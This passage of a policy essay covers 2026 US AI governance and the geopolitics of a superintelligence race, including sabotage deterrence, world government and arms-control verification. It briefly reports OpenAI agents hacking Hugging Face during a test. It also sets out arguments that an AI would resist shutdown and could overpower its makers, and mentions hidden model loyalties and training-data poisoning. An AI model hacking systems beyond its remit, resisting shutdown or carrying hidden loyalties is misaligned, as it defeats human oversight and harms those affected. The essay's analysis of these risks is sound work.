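The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* doesn't list helping someone to seize power among its named areas, although a company could add it. The layers apply to the companies, so they don't stop a president from ordering a model that is loyal to him. They could still help against an executive who wanted to give models a hidden loyalty, if the auditors had enough access to find it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and Basu (2026)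 summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The study of control and accountability could cover loyalty to one leader, if the advisers choose to include it. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War, will build a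 system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The system would not let anyone outside the government monitor what officials do with their own models.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The Accord is still nonbinding, according to a report that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes, so a company that misses a date does not break the law. The Accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

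Congress would have to make most of the rules for the government's own use of AI. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that one committee had approved some. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to put such rules into the yearly defence authorisation act. But Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version of the act in protest at the war with Iran, and in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called its future uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and have promised to oversee the Pentagon closely. Without a two-thirds majority in each chamber, they would need the president's signature on any law that limits him.

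They will also have a say over money, which the armed forces need every year as long as there are soldiers to pay. The administration asked for the $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in a separate package that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The Pentagon defends such packages as a flexible way to make large, one-time investments. After the Pentagon has bought the computers, a later Congress could refuse to pay for their electricity and upkeep, but it would have much less money to withhold than a Congress that has to pay 1.3 million people.

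## One state's superintelligence among rival states

Congress can restrain an American president by refusing him money, but it cannot restrain Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin that way. If feuding towns needed a common authority over them before they would settle their quarrels in court, armed states seem to need one too. People have often looked for one after a terrible war. President Truman carried in his wallet some lines by Tennyson about a "Parliament of man" that would end war, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*.

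Aschenbrenner does not call for a world state. But if superintelligence gives its holder a decisive advantage, one country that had it could impose its will on all the others. He therefore needs to explain either why a world monopoly would be safe or how to avoid one.

### Why one country's police may not be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

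An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Closing one country's physics departments would not have stopped someone abroad from making the same discovery, and a ban on glass would have been hard to enforce because broken glass lies everywhere. In his optimistic version of the story, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live with constant police raids and on-the-spot executions for owning the wrong materials.

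His hypothesis is that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

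If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, that is 800 people in a world of eight billion, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight. Even a country with perfect police would be in danger from countries without them, so Bostrom thinks a general solution would need much stronger policing and global governance.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says that other considerations could outweigh it. He also suggests narrower protections, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone buy the machines. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world was becoming vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Even if Bostrom is right, the world would need common rules that every country enforces, and several armed states might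 agree on those without any of them governing the rest.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) expected states to give up their separate monopolies of force eventually. He thought that people and groups fight largely for recognition, meaning that they want others to treat them as equals. With no government above them, states also build ever deadlier weapons out of fear. War becomes too destructive, and states that once felt self-sufficient have to recognise one another and then form a common identity. Wendt described five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and a world state. He guessed that the world state would arrive in 100 to 200 years.

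Wendt meant this as a prediction, not a recommendation. Shannon (2005) replied in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that very little apart from death is beyond human choice. The timing is also a problem. If superintelligence arrives in ten years and is as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects, whoever builds it will be the first world monopolist, and the long process that was supposed to give everyone a share in the new state will hardly have begun.

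Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, made a narrower case for worldwide law in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He condemned the attack and distinguished it from the force he supports. In a well-run state, he argued, force comes from a few sources whose rules ordinary people can learn. Someone who pays his taxes, for example, knows that nobody will shoot him over them. Even if the rules are unjust, people can predict them and keep out of trouble, which they can't do if any angry stranger might attack them.

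Yudkowsky wants a law of this kind against superintelligence. It would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in America. Under his plan, a treaty would confine all the specialised chips that train and run large AI models to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country secretly built another data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He thinks they should say so clearly in advance, because wars often begin when one government fails to predict what another will do.

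He denies that this would take a global tyranny. People in the 1940s feared that only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading to every country, but 80 years later there are nine nuclear states and no such dictatorship.

That precedent supports him on smaller states more than on great powers. His example of a country that might break the treaty is North Korea, which China and the United States together could certainly overpower. But neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. The Holy Roman Empire had the same problem, since its princes could carry out a judgment against a knight with 200 men but not against Frederick the Great. Predictability also depends on how a state behaves, not only on whether it has a monopoly. Stalin's police arrested people to meet quotas, so even obedient citizens could not be sure of avoiding arrest.

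### A ruler with no neighbours

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that states without a common superior live in a condition of war, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred a league of free republics to a single world monarchy. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

Wendt notes that Kant ruled out a world state partly because of the technology of his day. A king could not govern the whole earth if his orders took months to arrive. The AI surveillance that Patel described would cost about the same at any distance. AI therefore weakens Kant's reason for expecting a despotic world state to collapse, but not his reason for fearing one.

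Bryan Caplan, an economist who also defended competing protection agencies, argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that some totalitarian governments ended because foreign armies defeated them. Others ended because the founder died and later leaders lost faith in the system, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbours, and better surveillance could help it stop dissent before it spread. Caplan guessed that such a government had a 5 per cent chance of arising within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand. He could not test this estimate, but his reasons for fearing such a government do not depend on it.

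Suppose any country has a 2 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian in the next century. In a world of ten equal and independent countries, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them will. If there is only one country, the chance is 2 per cent, but everyone would live under the tyranny. The average person runs the same risk in both worlds. But in the world of ten, if one country becomes totalitarian, the other nine can take in refugees, shelter an opposition and show people that life could be better.

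About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall stopped the exodus. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, and the rebels who ended the Rwandan genocide had organised in Uganda. These outsiders did not have to be virtuous to help. Vietnam's government, for example, was itself a dictatorship.

A supporter of world government can answer that foreign enemies also give tyrants an excuse for mass killing, as Rummel's cases suggest, and that a world state would at least have no foreign wars. It might also be rich enough to treat everyone well while its rulers gave up very little. But people would then depend on the rulers' continued kindness, and nobody outside could help them if it ended.

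### A coalition with a lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its closest democratic allies to build superintelligence together. He takes the wartime Quebec Agreement as his model and suggests including Britain, Japan and South Korea, among others. The coalition would offer a share of the peaceful benefits to a wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

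This plan depends on the coalition's lead. If the coalition were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be well ahead, but it couldn't do that with a lead of only three months. Aschenbrenner also hopes that China would accept the coalition's safety rules once it saw that it had lost the race.

The Quebec Agreement is a worrying precedent for the allies. It formally gave Britain a veto over the use of atomic bombs, but the Americans had the bombs, and Britain gave up the veto in 1948, after Congress had ended nuclear cooperation. Japan and South Korea would be in a stronger position as long as the United States needed their factories to make chips and chipmaking equipment, but a superintelligence that could design and run new factories might end that need.

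In 2024, the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar asked whether the West should have a single advanced AI project or several. Merging the companies' projects would stop them racing one another and might help the government protect the models from spies. But a single national project could also alarm China into racing harder, and it would be a more tempting target for spies. Davidson and Hadshar were unsure whether the overall effect on racing and security would be good or bad. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, since nobody outside it would have a comparable system. They concluded that centralising was probably a mistake.

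This answer applies Madison's reasoning within the coalition but leaves the coalition's rivalry with China in place. Several projects could check one another only if the government did not control all of them and none pulled far ahead.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but point out that the dictator could be American. They also think his plan rests on two assumptions. The first is that China would let America finish without starting a preventive war, and would then either give in to threats or be disarmed without unacceptable losses. The second is that the American government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so, since it speaks of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern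 about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The most developed alternative would stop any country from getting that far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that China would have good reason to stop an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence before it finished. If America kept control of the system, it could dominate China, and if it lost control, the system could kill people in both countries.

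They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each side knows that a bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage, so neither makes one. Rivals would begin with the least violent measures:

- Spying on the project, for example by breaking into its engineers' phones and messages.
- Secret sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
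- Open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or its power plant.
- Missile or bomb attacks on the data centre or the power plant.
- Threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country could not easily protect its data centres from rivals. Burying a large one could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. The researchers want governments to agree not to build such defences, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

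They also propose ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments should make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres far from cities, and stop chips from reaching terrorists and reckless states. They should let rivals inspect their data centres, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. The inspections would keep rivals from mistaking an ordinary data centre that runs chatbots for a bid for world power.

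Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would work reliably. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

A government that relies on sabotage to deter its rivals must judge how close a secret AI project is to success, which is much harder than noticing a nuclear attack on its own territory. Mistakes could be common. Suppose 100 large AI projects are running and two are bids for monopoly. If spies identify 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the harmless ones, they will flag on average 1.8 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones. If every flagged project were attacked, nearly three-quarters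 of the attacks would hit harmless ones.

Inspections would reduce these errors, but Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause in AI development partly because nobody could verify it. If inspectors can tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary data centre, they can also verify a pause. If they can't, rivals will often sabotage the wrong projects. Unlike a bare promise to pause, though, the threat of sabotage gives a government a reason to let the inspectors in.

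Mutual deterrence would also prolong armed rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to postpone superintelligence, and it would work only if every serious attempt to build superintelligence failed for as long as the standoff lasted.

### A race that may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. They assume, as Aschenbrenner does, that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

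The danger of war comes from Hobbes's logic of striking first. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack while it still has one, probably with a limited strike that it hopes won't start a full war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid such an attack. China could fail to notice what superintelligence means, but then America would have no need to race. America could keep its project secret, but the huge data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China could believe that it had a good chance of winning, but then America would have no lead that let it slow down for safety. Chinese spying would erase the American lead if it succeeded, and China would have more reason to attack if it failed.

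A system that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if it stopped obeying its makers. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely such a loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely in the world Aschenbrenner describes. One country could get decisively ahead only if AI improved very quickly, they reason, and that would leave little time to learn how to control it.

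Rendall and colleagues think AI systems already give cause for concern. They point to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A system could harm people without hating them, by taking resources they need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal.

Competition could also lead officials to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said he would accept a chance of at most three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

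The remaining danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is that America wins and keeps control of its system but loses its democracy. Whoever commanded a system powerful enough to defeat China could also use it to overpower Congress. Katzke and Futerman cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who warned in a 2024 essay that superintelligence would have powers traditionally credited to gods. Deudney's theory of mutual restraint drew on the early United States. Republican government has survived because citizens and institutions together could stop any ruler. If nothing can stop the holder of superintelligence, careful rules about who commands it may not help.

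This is a serious problem for both Aschenbrenner's coalition and the world government Deudney prefers, whose members would restrain one another. Dividing the authority to use superintelligence might still work, but the division would have to be in place before anyone had the finished system, and a race would leave little time to negotiate it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off holding back, and they use a game-theoretic example to show why they think this is possible. Each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to print these last two payoffs the wrong way round, but only this version fits their explanation.) Racing is therefore the better choice only for a country that expects its rival to race. They call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in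 which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than one-ninth (about 11 per cent), so even poor inspections might be enough. But the result depends on how good it would be to race alone and win.

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
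|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about the left-hand column. He would put a high value on an American victory because he thinks it could protect freedom and bring a safe peace. Katzke and Futerman put a low value on it because they expect war, loss of control or tyranny. If American leaders think they can win safely, they will see a prisoner's dilemma even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers.

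Trust would be easier to build if China were not racing. Rendall and colleagues say it does not appear to be, at least in public, and cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American actors had almost entirely constructed the story of a race to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying behind that story, and they may profit if the government believes it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that there is a race, but a government that was racing would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

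Rendall and colleagues' simplest objection is that the United States may lose a race to superintelligence, and this is hard to answer. At most one country can win, and racing encourages a rival to compete when it might otherwise have stayed out.

### How decisive the lead would be

Aschenbrenner and most of his critics assume that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that even brilliant ideas take time to have an effect, because armies still have to buy, build and learn to use new weapons. He also thinks that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

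Suppose a country hides 200 nuclear missile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of getting them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995 per cent against each launcher. By Waltz's reasoning, a government that might lose its cities would not attack with a lower success rate.

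But the attempts might not be independent. A superintelligence that broke into the system for sending launch orders could disable every launcher at once. Other analysts fear sensors that reveal submarines in the open ocean, or a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon's argument is strongest when an attacker has to find and destroy many separate weapons, and weaker when the attacker finds a flaw that all the weapons share. The defender could reduce such flaws by using several separate systems, some of them old and simple.

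Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is fair, but the difficulty of imagining superintelligence also weakens confident claims that it would defeat every defence.

If Fearon is right, the case for rushing to superintelligence is much weaker, because a country that came second could still defend itself. The dangers that *The Manhattan Trap* describes would also shrink, since rivals would have less reason to attack. The country that came first could still gain a great deal without nuclear dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe weapons such as a cyberattack that suddenly destroys a country's power grid, which could give the attacker wide influence without undermining nuclear deterrence.

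But a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead has the same reason to strike as one that is right, so fear alone may be enough to start a war. AI is much harder to count than missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who was ahead. The danger is greater because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own.

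### Talks and proposals to slow down

Axios reported that after Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel might keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters more if each is prepared to sabotage the other's projects. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

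Proposals to slow development go further. Rendall and colleagues list several, including *AI 2040*, a plan that Thomas Larsen and others published in July, and Will MacAskill's call for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for coordination among companies and cooperation among governments, and Sam Altman said he agreed. OpenAI followed in November with its proposal to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Trump, who has said that whoever wins AI wins, has played down the calls for a slowdown.

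Inspectors might be able to verify a limit for now. Katzke and Futerman argue that states keep arms agreements most easily when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Verification could become harder if developers learn to train such a system across many small sites or with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make widely available hardware sufficient in the long run. A treaty that relied on counting large data centres would then need new inspection methods or much more intrusive policing, of the sort Bostrom described.

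Rendall and colleagues think countries could share research on AI safety even if they agree on nothing else, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. AI safety research is harder to share without helping a rival's army, because a method that makes an AI system obey its makers also makes it a more reliable weapon, whereas a lock only stops a weapon from working.
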